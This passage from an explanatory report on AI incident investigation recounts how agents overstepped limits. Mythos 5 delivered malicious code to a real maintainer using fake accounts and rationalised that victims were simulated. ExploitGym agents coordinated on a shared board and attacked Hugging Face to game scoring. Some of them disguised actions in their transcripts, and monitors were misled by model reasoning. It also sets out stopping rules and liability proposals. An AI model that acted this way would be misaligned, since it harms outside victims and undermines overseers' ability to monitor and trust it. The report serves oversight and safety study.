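Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. If the two models were equally prone to overstep, there would be only about a 2% chance of GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for at most one of the ten runs. Both calculations assume independent runs, but these were not fully independent because some agents found and used accounts left behind by earlier agents.

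The institute counted 17 separate actions by Mythos 5 across nine runs. Each of those runs contained at least one, so no single run had more than nine. Most of the activity formed one sustained effort, but the other eight runs show that the problem was not confined to one run. The remaining 34 runs stayed within bounds, so even with a model that has this weakness, one instance overstepping would have been a poor reason to assume that any particular other instance had too.

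The exercise itself also contributed. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Impossible tasks may well push models towards drastic solutions, as Anthropic also suspects. But the institute notes that Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Running the same exercise many times with and without the fault would show how much the faulty prompt mattered.

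### The two investigations of October

The institute and Anthropic each investigated the incident and published their findings on the same day in October. They shared transcripts and discussed results, so any agreement between them is weaker confirmation than if they had worked independently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the most serious transcript in the most depth and covers the other eight separately. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying the most serious run and then testing eight models on new scenarios.

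Their replays began just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced the earlier transcript with a summary and edited that, so that new facts would not contradict hundreds of earlier steps. They removed words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and let the model continue 25 times at each. In other replays, they asked it about the maintainer instead.

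After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it went on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The investigators counted preparing an attack as continuing it. With 25 replays, the true chance of stopping could be as high as 11%. When they added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, the model continued it in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%).

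The instances that answered questions and the instances that kept attacking had the same weights and the same summary, and differed only in whether they next had to answer or continue the task. An interview with a suspect model can therefore mislead investigators about what the model would do during a task. The size of the gap between a model's answers and its actions depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models often answered correctly and attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

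Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them supported carrying on. Less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid reasons, so lack of ability is not a good explanation. The investigators call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions helped the model finish its tasks, though they had no access to the training details.

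As in Anthropic's September assessment, the reasoning got worse during the run. The longer Mythos 5 kept attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain this, since in 18 of 25 runs a second model that saw only the tool calls and their results judged that they suggested the maintainer was real.

For the new scenarios, the investigators used an evaluation that UK AISI had introduced in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It consists of 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting from a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Most models ran each exercise several times, so their runs are not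 all independent and the effective sample size is smaller than the number of runs.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 therefore did something severely harmful in about a third of the runs in Anthropic's simulation, but almost never delivered an attack in the institute's. The two simulations used different scenarios and measures, and Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than the other two models in both simulations, and that ranking is much more reliable than either set of rates.

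A low rate can also mean that a model could not attack. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. The newer Claude models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 also ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further in longer ones.

### Why the newer models attacked less

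XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model, but disagree on why its successors behaved better. The two explanations are that the newer models were better trained and that they realised they were being tested.

Anthropic's best evidence for training as the cause is the experiment with two branches from one snapshot. Anthropic also found that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to do something severe, even when they had decided the setting was fake.

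Järviniemi and colleagues are not convinced that training made the newer models safer in real work. In their scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The newer Claude models considered this far more often, and they attacked least. They may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

A model that thinks its victims are simulated has less reason to hold back, so this belief tends to raise the rate of attacks. It is easy to confuse with the belief that someone is checking the model's conduct, which gives the model more reason to hold back and tends to lower the rate. Anthropic's finding about fake settings concerns the first belief and does little to resolve a worry about the second.

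Both explanations could also be true, since the same training might make a model more careful and better at spotting tests. A more direct check would be to compare the new and old models only on runs where neither shows signs of suspecting a test, although a model may suspect one without writing that it does. Records of real work would be better evidence still. Until someone settles the matter, the firm would be unwise to assume that switching to a newer model has removed the fault just because that model passes the old test.

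### Fresh starts and inherited transcripts

Replays from the middle of an incident begin after the model has already done something wrong. A model that continues the wrongdoing in such a replay might never have started it on its own. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested both whether models would start sabotage and whether they would continue it, placing four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company.

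When starting fresh, none of the four models sabotaged the research. The institute then used a separate model to write transcripts in which an assistant had begun sabotage, cut them off at various points, and gave them to the four models to continue. Mythos Preview, a different model from Mythos 5, actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

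If *s* is the chance that a model starts down a harmful path and *c* is the chance that it continues once there, the chance of a completed act is *s* × *c*. A continuation rate of 7% matters little if the model never starts, but it matters more if something else can start the harmful path, such as another model whose task it takes over or an attacker who writes the beginning of the transcript. For this reason, UK AISI regards its continuation results as less direct evidence, and says it is unclear whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to begin it.

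Opus 4.7 never continued a sabotage attempt in these tests, but it attacked a real company in four separate runs of one of Anthropic's exercises. In those runs it had a hard task and a mistaken idea of what it was allowed to do, but no earlier misconduct to continue. All four models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so their clean record from a fresh start is weaker evidence than it looks.

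For the theft, the firm needs both kinds of run. Suppose the model pays in 70% of replays that start after the instance has decided to trust the sender, but makes that decision in only 5% of fresh runs. The chance of payment by that route is 5% of 70%, or 3.5%. The firm would greatly overestimate the danger from the other 999 instances if it relied on the 70% alone, and would underestimate the danger from any that have already decided to trust the thief if it relied on the 3.5% alone.

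### Simulated tools and model graders

An investigator can't let the model attack real people or send real money during a replay. Until the replay departs from the original run, the firm can feed the model the tool results in the transcript. After that, new results have to be made up. Anthropic and the institute both used another model for this, and the results it makes up are sometimes unconvincing. In 89% of runs across the institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated, so the institute left that model out of its main analysis of the replays.

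A model in a simulation is right when it says its surroundings are fake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never did anything severe in its simulated exercises while describing both the systems and the people as real. This might mean the model would behave well if it were sure they were real. But Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation during its actual attack, so the institute recommends treating bad conduct in a simulation as serious evidence whatever the model says about its surroundings. A replica of the firm's payment system with realistic names and balances would make the model less likely to think its surroundings are fake.

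Both organisations also relied on models to classify thousands of replays. In the sabotage tests, these graders reported a few cases of sabotage from fresh starts, but human reviewers found these reports were wrong. An unsound justification can also mislead a grader. One of Anthropic's model-based monitors for dangerous conduct flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it did not.

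Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. If a grader misses a fifth of all payments, an edit that cuts the true rate from 10% to 5% will appear to cut it from 8% to 4%, which is still a halving. The comparison is unreliable if the edit also changes how persuasively the model explains itself, because the grader may then miss a larger share of payments in one condition than in the other. The firm can avoid this problem when measuring the theft itself by checking the balance of the thief's account in the simulated bank.

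## Monitoring many instances and deciding which others to stop

Replays can take days, and the firm's other 999 instances go on reading email in the meantime. The firm has to decide which of them to stop before it knows the cause of the theft. How well it can choose depends largely on what it was already recording.

### Records that make instances comparable

For every instance, the firm should record the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. If one of these is faulty, the firm can then list every instance that shares the fault. It should also record each instance's parent, meaning any earlier instance whose history it continues, and the point where the two histories separate. Suppose the instance that paid the thief had decided on Monday to trust the sender, and the firm forked it on Tuesday to handle a second client. The copy would have inherited that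 decision, and the firm could not tell this from the copy's model version or system prompt.

The firm should also record contact between instances by logging what each one writes to shared notes, files or message channels and what each one reads from them. If the thief's bank details are in the shared notes, the log of writes identifies the instance that put them there, but the firm needs the log of reads to find the instances that might use them.

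Logging should not depend on other safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. The setting affected about 133 million exchanges, and anyone looking for the suspicious ones later had to search the raw transcripts.

### Pooling alerts

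A payment by one instance is evidence about the others, so the firm should count payments across all its clients. Suppose the first hundred forged emails lead to three payments, each at a client with a different account manager. Each manager sees one odd payment and may attribute it to bad luck. If the firm starts from Beta(0.1, 9.9), the prior used earlier, three payments in a hundred emails raise its estimate of the model's propensity from 1% to 3.1/110, or 2.8%.

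The total is also much less predictable than it would be if the instances were independent. Suppose that 1,000 instances each receive one forged email, that each has a 1% chance of paying, and that the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.09. The expected number of payments is 10. If *n* is the number of instances, *m* the chance of payment and ρ the correlation, the variance of the total is

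*nm*(1 − *m*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With no correlation, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of 0.09 multiplies the variance by about 91, so the standard deviation rises to about 30.

Most of the risk therefore lies in rare but very bad outcomes. A Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution gives almost exactly this correlation, with a 63% chance that no instance pays and about a 2% chance that more than a hundred do. At $40,000 a payment, the firm would probably lose nothing but might lose over $4 million.

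A firm that wrongly assumed independence would also misinterpret a week with thirty payments. That count would be more than six standard deviations above the average, so the firm would look for something that had changed, such as an update to the model. If the instances are correlated, the model may simply have had a propensity of about 3% from the start.

### A stopping rule

Let *p* be the probability that an instance does harm while the firm investigates, *H* the cost of that harm, and *S* the cost of suspending the instance. Suspension is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *S*, which means *p* is greater than *S*/*H*. If suspending an instance costs $800 in late payments and extra work, and a theft would cost $40,000, the firm should suspend every instance whose probability of theft is above 800/40,000, or 2%.

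Here is how the rule applies after the first payment, if every instance will receive one forged email before the investigation ends:

| What the firm believed about the instance before the theft | Chance that it pays now | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, prior of Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10% | Stop |
| Different client, same prior, correlation of 0.5 between propensities | 5.5% | Stop |
| Same set-up, prior of Beta(1, 99) | 1.98% | Keep running, just |
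| Client's instructions cut the propensity to a tenth | 1% | Keep running |
| Same set-up, and the model had refused 300 forgeries in tests | 0.35% | Keep running |

With the prior in the second row, any correlation above about 0.11 puts an instance over the threshold. So the firm may have good reason to stop hundreds of instances that would never have paid, and suspending them doesn't imply that they are to blame.

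The probability has to include the chance that the instance receives a forged email at all. If only one instance in ten will receive one during the investigation, the 10% in the first row becomes 1%, and the instance can keep running. But a thief who has just succeeded will probably try again, so the firm shouldn't rely on last month's number of forgeries to estimate that chance.

A milder measure is justified at a lower probability. If blocking changes to bank details costs $40 per instance, it is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.1%, as it is in every row of the table. The firm could block these changes on all instances at once, suspend only the instances above 2%, and lift the suspensions as test results came in. After one payment, 44 refusals in a row from independent test runs would bring the estimate in the first row down to 2%.

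The rule assumes that costs add up, which may not be true. A hundred thefts might bankrupt the firm and so cost more than a hundred times as much as one. If so, the firm should stop instances at a probability lower than 2%, because correlation makes such a run of thefts more likely. But suspending all 999 might drive clients away, which would make each suspension more expensive.

### False alarms

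The table applies only if the payment really was a theft, and an automated monitor will sometimes flag a legitimate payment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 instances pay a thief, and a monitor flags 90% of payments to thieves and 1% of other payments. It will raise about 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so slightly less than half of its alerts will be correct. Such an alert raises the estimate for other instances with the same set-up to about 5%, which is still enough to stop them.

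If the monitor flags 10% of everything else, there will be about 99 false alerts, and only 8% of alerts will be correct. The firm should still hold the flagged payment, because 8% is above the threshold. But the estimate for the other instances rises only to about 1.7%, so the firm should call the supplier before stopping anything else. False alarms can also be correlated. If a large supplier changes its invoice format, the monitor may wrongly flag fifty instances in one morning.

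People can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but they all downloaded software from a shared store. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for each other there.

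The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents apparently did this mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored, so that they could be marked as passing tasks they couldn't solve.

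Agents had already used the store to communicate in May, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts how slowly the company connected the events. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that its own incident was the attack Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

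### Why 700 out of 1,200 is not a propensity

The 1,200 agents were the ones that had found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat. They were far from a random sample, so 700 out of 1,200, or 58%, doesn't estimate the chance that an instance of the model will attack an outside company. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (it has not published the number), 700 is 2.3% of them. That doesn't estimate the chance either, because most of those agents never saw the board and so never had the choice.

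The agents also influenced each other. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose to over 90% within hours. The agents' contexts had changed, though their weights had not. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions were 0.5 (an invented figure), the 1,200 decisions would carry about as much information as two independent ones.

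The agents ran on two models. METR estimates that about 95% of those in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. METR's main search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 instances of the research model and 122 of Sol. On those figures, roughly 62% of the research model's instances on the board attacked, compared with 29% of Sol's. The 95% and 5% shares are approximate, so the gap might be smaller or larger, but the overall rate of 58% may not describe either model.

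To measure a propensity, someone would have to put fresh instances in the same position one at a time, some with the board and some without. METR could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack for its own models, with a board where other agents had left notes on how to carry it out. Anthropic tested eight ordinary models, and none attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation can't establish how often OpenAI's models would attack, but it suggests that some models won't join an attack just because they find such a board.

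### Shared disposition and contact

Two instances may do the same thing because they share a disposition, or because one influenced the other. On 9 July an agent on the OpenAI board created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, frustrated with the crowded main list, created its own mailbox and thought it was starting a new convention. METR believes the second agent had not seen the first mailbox. The two agents probably acted alike because they were similar models facing the same problem. Later, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox and copied the idea.

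A shared disposition was probably also the main cause of Opus 4.7's four attacks on a real company, mentioned earlier. The company had almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and Anthropic found no coordination between the runs. But contact between instances is hard to rule out completely, because during the attack the model came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

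Instances can have contact without running at the same time. In the UK AISI incident, one agent left later agents instructions for reusing its accounts, and they did reuse them. It also posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise.

Contact can also restrain instances. One agent on the OpenAI board asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. A different agent noticed that someone had uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, decided this was malicious, and refused to take part. It had read the same board as the attackers, so a shared disposition and contact did not make it certain that every instance would join in.

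None of the agents warned a human, though METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. The firm should not count on its instances to report each other.

The firm could separate the two causes in its own case by comparing instances that had read the shared notes with instances that had not. Suppose 40 instances had read the notes before a forged email arrived and 12 of them paid, while only 4 of 400 others paid. The difference between 30% and 1% suggests that the notes led to the payments. But perhaps instances consult the notes mainly when an email already confuses them, in which case the readers would have paid more often anyway. The firm could settle this by replaying the 12 cases with the notes removed. Until then, it should stop every instance that has read the notes, whatever its client or instructions, and can leave the others running.

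### How far to trust the records

METR could compare the agents only because it could trace messages to the instances that wrote them. In a random sample of 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93, identified the likely author of six, and could not place one. Two of the six came from an agent that a technical fault had reset to an earlier state. The messages stayed on the board, and the agent later saw them and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. A log of parents and branching points would have recorded both histories.

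The names that agents used on the board identified them less reliably. Each name usually referred to the same agent, but one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents then began using digital signatures, though at least one accepted a signed message without checking the signature. The firm should assign identifiers itself, from outside the instances.

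METR also estimates that agents disguised actions in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, so that the record shows a different command or result from the real one. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it warns that more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. The firm could reduce this risk by checking its transcripts against records that the instances cannot alter, such as the bank's own list of payments.

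METR describes other limits too. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove confidential details from the report. OpenAI had erased the board on 6 July, so earlier messages were gone, and METR saw only one transcript from before then. Many later transcripts had gaps, so METR had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

METR had far too much text for people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. This is the limitation most relevant to monitoring, because Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second instance of Sol to review the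 case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

A second monitor running the same model therefore helps less than it seems to. If two monitors each miss 10% of thefts independently, 1% of thefts will get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% will. Using a different model for the second monitor may help, as long as it makes different mistakes.

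Alert counts can also mislead when the firm compares instances. Anthropic tested how one of its monitors would have handled three of its own incidents. The monitor would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Ranking the three by alerts would have made the research model look by far the safest, although it too had broken into another organisation's system.

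### What each response stops

The narrowest response is to block a single action. After its incidents, Anthropic deployed a monitor for its tests that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A mistaken block does little harm, so the monitor can act on weak evidence.

Ending a run stops everything its instances are doing. On 28 July UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Within an hour it had ended every run of the exercise and isolated the machines. It then had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, because later instances could have kept using it.

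A plan can also continue after the run that produced it ends. The agent that started the main OpenAI board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not determine why they stopped. Activity fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

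Cutting contact between instances works only while they stay apart. OpenAI erased every message on the board on 6 July. It restarted its tests on 7 July with many of the same impossible tasks, and by the following afternoon the agents' shared disposition had led them to find a new way to exchange messages. To prevent this, OpenAI would also have had to isolate the store or fix the tasks.

The broadest response is to withdraw the weights, as OpenAI did with its research model. This stops every instance of the model, including any not yet identified. Withdrawal would not by itself have stopped the instances of Sol, which could still have read the board. It also made replay impossible for outside investigators. It would be better to end all ordinary use of the model and keep a sealed copy for testing.

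If OpenAI had applied the 2% rule on 11 July, it would have stopped every agent that had read the board, since over 90% of those agents were joining the attack. It would probably have stopped the other agents too, because any agent with an impossible task and access to the store might find the board within hours.

### Searching for similar cases

After one incident, the firm also needs to find out whether others have already happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to select the transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered that set only while gathering material for METR.

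The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which a Claude model then reviewed. The model found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The company also knew about the four when it designed the search, so the search may be better at finding similar incidents than unfamiliar ones. Because a Claude model did the reviewing, it may also have overlooked the kinds of mistakes that Claude models tend to make.

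METR's experience suggests how to choose the transcripts. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later searched for every agent that had accessed the message board, whatever it had done there, which raised the coverage to over 90%. The second search also found agents that had used the board without attacking anyone, which must be counted to calculate a rate.

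The firm should likewise collect every transcript in which an instance read an email asking to change bank details, including those in which it refused. If the firm collects only the transcripts that led to mistaken payments, it may find six and not know whether instances had read ten forged emails or ten thousand.

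## Assigning legal responsibility when the same model acts many times

After the firm finds the cause of the theft, someone still has to bear the $40,000 loss. Courts can often decide who without counting instances. Air Canada was liable for what its chatbot told a passenger, regardless of which instance had produced the answer. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as part of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

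Counting instances is necessary when nobody knows whose instance caused the harm, or when a victim wants to use one instance's failure to prove something about another. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company to deal with unknown ownership. Courts and regulators already have rules for using one failure as evidence about another, which they developed for pacemakers, machines and cars.

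### Finding the person behind an instance

In the story, the householder's Claude agent and its seventeen copies end up on a defence contractor's access point, and nobody claims the agent named in the log. Linking an agent to a human is the "thin" problem. Arbel and colleagues suggest one possible answer in this case, which is that a stranger got past the safeguards of a single instance of GPT-7, which then started fifteen instances of an open model, and these laid a trap for an innocent Claude. Anyone who blamed Claude's developer because of the name in the log would then have the wrong defendant. Even careful users might be liable, so they too have a reason to make their agents hard to trace. Starting a new instance is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

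The "thick" problem is telling the AIs themselves apart. A court that can't distinguish two suspects can sometimes penalise both. Arbel and colleagues cite a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father. Neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. Penalising all eighteen Claudes would punish the guilty one, but it would also punish the others for something they may have had no chance to prevent.

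### A company for the seventeen copies

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

1. The householder registers an A-corp and puts some money into it. A public register shows that it exists and who owns it.
2. The original Claude agent receives the master key, a secret code with which it can sign actions on the company's behalf.
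3. When the agent copies itself, it gives each copy a token, which is a signed permission with limits. Instance 1 may look at network settings but not change them. Instance 12 may spend up to $100. The GPT-7 service may read the settings and give advice, and the small Qwen agents may only take notes on nearby routers.
4. A bank or seller that deals with one of the copies checks its token against the register. It does not have to decide whether instances 1 and 12 are the same agent.
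5. When the FBI arrives, investigators find the token that authorised the connection, trace it back to the master key, and so identify the company and the householder.
6. The A-corp pays for the harm. It can't plead that one copy disobeyed, because the copies have no separate existence in law. The householder can lose whatever he put into the company, and more if he ordered the intrusion or was negligent himself.

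The fifth step depends on whether the access point required a token. The access point in the story accepted a default password, so an instance could have connected without signing anything. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use of credentials would not be enough, so they want the law to require agents to carry them and businesses to check them. They suggest making a business that fails to check jointly liable. That would help with banks and shops, but much less with a badly secured router.

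The A-corp leaves the AIs to solve the thick problem themselves. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so whichever agent holds the master key has a strong reason to share it only with agents with the same goals. An A-corp whose managers work against each other will go broke. Those that survive should behave like single agents, so a fine should influence them as it would a single agent.

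They apply this to two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Either booking might satisfy both instances, or they might compete. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it can start by letting the other arrange a car to the airport, then give it more authority as trust grows. In effect, the instances have to estimate the distance between their goals, and a bad estimate costs them money.

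However, copies that share goals can still make the same mistake. Eighteen copies could cooperate perfectly and all be fooled by the same forged email. The A-corp would identify who has to pay for that, but its internal discipline would not make the copies less likely to be fooled.

### Whether "rogue agents" are the right subject

Some critics think investigators should pay less attention to the agents. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions and that a company benefits when investigators treat its failures as a mystery about machine behaviour. Their main example is OpenAI's conduct around the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, an alert revealed that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software store OpenAI's agents used. OpenAI made partial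 repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. The company did not shut down its research models until 23 July. An investigator could ask whether each of those decisions was reasonable without first working out how many agents there were.

Arbel and colleagues could agree with most of this. Under their proposal, a person who negligently builds or uses a harmful AI remains liable, and acting through an A-corp is no defence. They would add that sometimes an agent does something nobody could have foreseen, even though everyone involved took reasonable care. The two sides partly disagree about how common such cases are. The critics have the better argument about OpenAI in July, because staff had several warnings and several chances to stop.

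The criticism is harder to answer on limited liability. If the householder puts $5,000 into the A-corp and it causes $1 million of damage, the victim may recover only $5,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital for its risks, and that lawmakers could remove the limit if it works badly. They also argue that making an owner pay for harm he could not practically have prevented deters nothing. But he could have chosen not to run the agent, or to run it less, and the victim needs compensation either way. Compulsory insurance would meet that need better than the A-corp does.

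Others object to giving AI-run companies legal standing. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that this would hand AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel and colleagues replied in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that agents are entering those systems anyway and that registration would at least make their assets reachable. They criticize the bill for making these companies pay for harm their agents cause without giving victims a way to find out which company's agents were involved. A register does not require legal personhood, though. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which each AI system is a legal object attached to an identified person or company.

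### One pacemaker and the rest of its series

The law already allows one unit's failure to count against another. The leading European case is *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (C-503/13), which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2015. A manufacturer had found that a seal in some of its pacemakers might gradually fail, which could drain the battery and stop the device without warning. It advised doctors to consider replacing them. Surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two German patients, and the old devices were gone before any expert had examined them. When a health insurer claimed the cost of the original implants, the company objected that nobody had shown those two to be faulty.

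The Court held that if products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any of them as defective without proof that the particular one has the fault. It based this on how much safety patients are entitled to expect from a device that keeps them alive. The chance that any given pacemaker would fail could be well below half, but as with the firm's stopping rule, a small probability was enough because the possible harm was so serious.

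The judgment also covered implanted defibrillators with a magnetic switch that could stick. Doctors could turn the switch off and leave the device in place. The Court told the German judges to decide whether that was sufficient. If it was, the manufacturer would not have to pay for replacement surgery. The firm faces a similar choice between blocking changes to bank details and suspending an instance.

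For the pacemakers, belonging to the same series serves as the measure of distance. Two AI instances with the same weights are in one way more alike than two pacemakers, whose materials always vary slightly. But the pacemakers all did the same job in similar surroundings, while one instance may pay invoices and another write poems. A judge in an AI case would therefore need to know whether the fault and the danger were both present in the second use.

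### Similar accidents in American courts

In US product cases, a victim can usually introduce evidence of other accidents only if they were "substantially similar" to hers. *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca*, a 1992 federal appeals decision about a helicopter crash, states the usual rule that the required similarity depends on what she wants to prove. The accidents must be highly similar to hers if she is using them to show that the product is dangerous, but less so if she is using them to show that the manufacturer knew of a possible danger.

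Suppose a second firm loses money to a forged email, sues the model's developer, and wants to tell the jury about the $40,000 theft. If the firm offers the theft as proof that the model is defective, it should show that both instances had the same weights, received similar emails and could send money, and that the difference in their prompts didn't matter. Replays that swap the two prompts would be good evidence of that last point. If the firm wants to prove only that the developer had been warned, it may be enough to show that the developer received a report about a model of this kind paying a thief.

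A difference between two instances counts under this test only if it affects the point in dispute, so there is no single threshold of distance. A different client name would be irrelevant. But if one instance had been instructed to trust every email, a court could exclude the earlier theft as proof of a defect in the model, even if the two prompts were otherwise identical.

A developer may want to respond with evidence that the model behaved well on other occasions. Many US courts admit evidence that a product caused no accidents if it was used under similar conditions throughout. In a case about a forged invoice, the developer might meet that condition by showing that the model had refused a thousand other forgeries, but not by showing that it had handled a million ordinary invoices.

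### One crash and 950 cars

Regulators and manufacturers of driverless cars have gone furthest in treating many units as a single unit. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, although only one had dragged a pedestrian.

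In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few of the 950 cars would ever have repeated the accident. But the injury could be severe, and a software update costs little per car, so it made sense to update all of them.

A recall by Waymo, a rival company, shows even more directly why shared software matters. In Phoenix in December 2023, one of its cars hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both times, the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo later recalled the software in 444 vehicles.

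Both recalls use the software version as the measure of distance between cars. They cover every car without the corrected software, regardless of its passenger or route. An AI developer could only partly copy this approach, because a deployer can change a model's behaviour through a prompt without changing its version number.

Judges and regulators did not develop these rules for language models, so the last three columns of this table are inferences.

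| Rule | What plays the part of distance | Would a new prompt break the similarity? | Would a new tool? | Would fine-tuning? |
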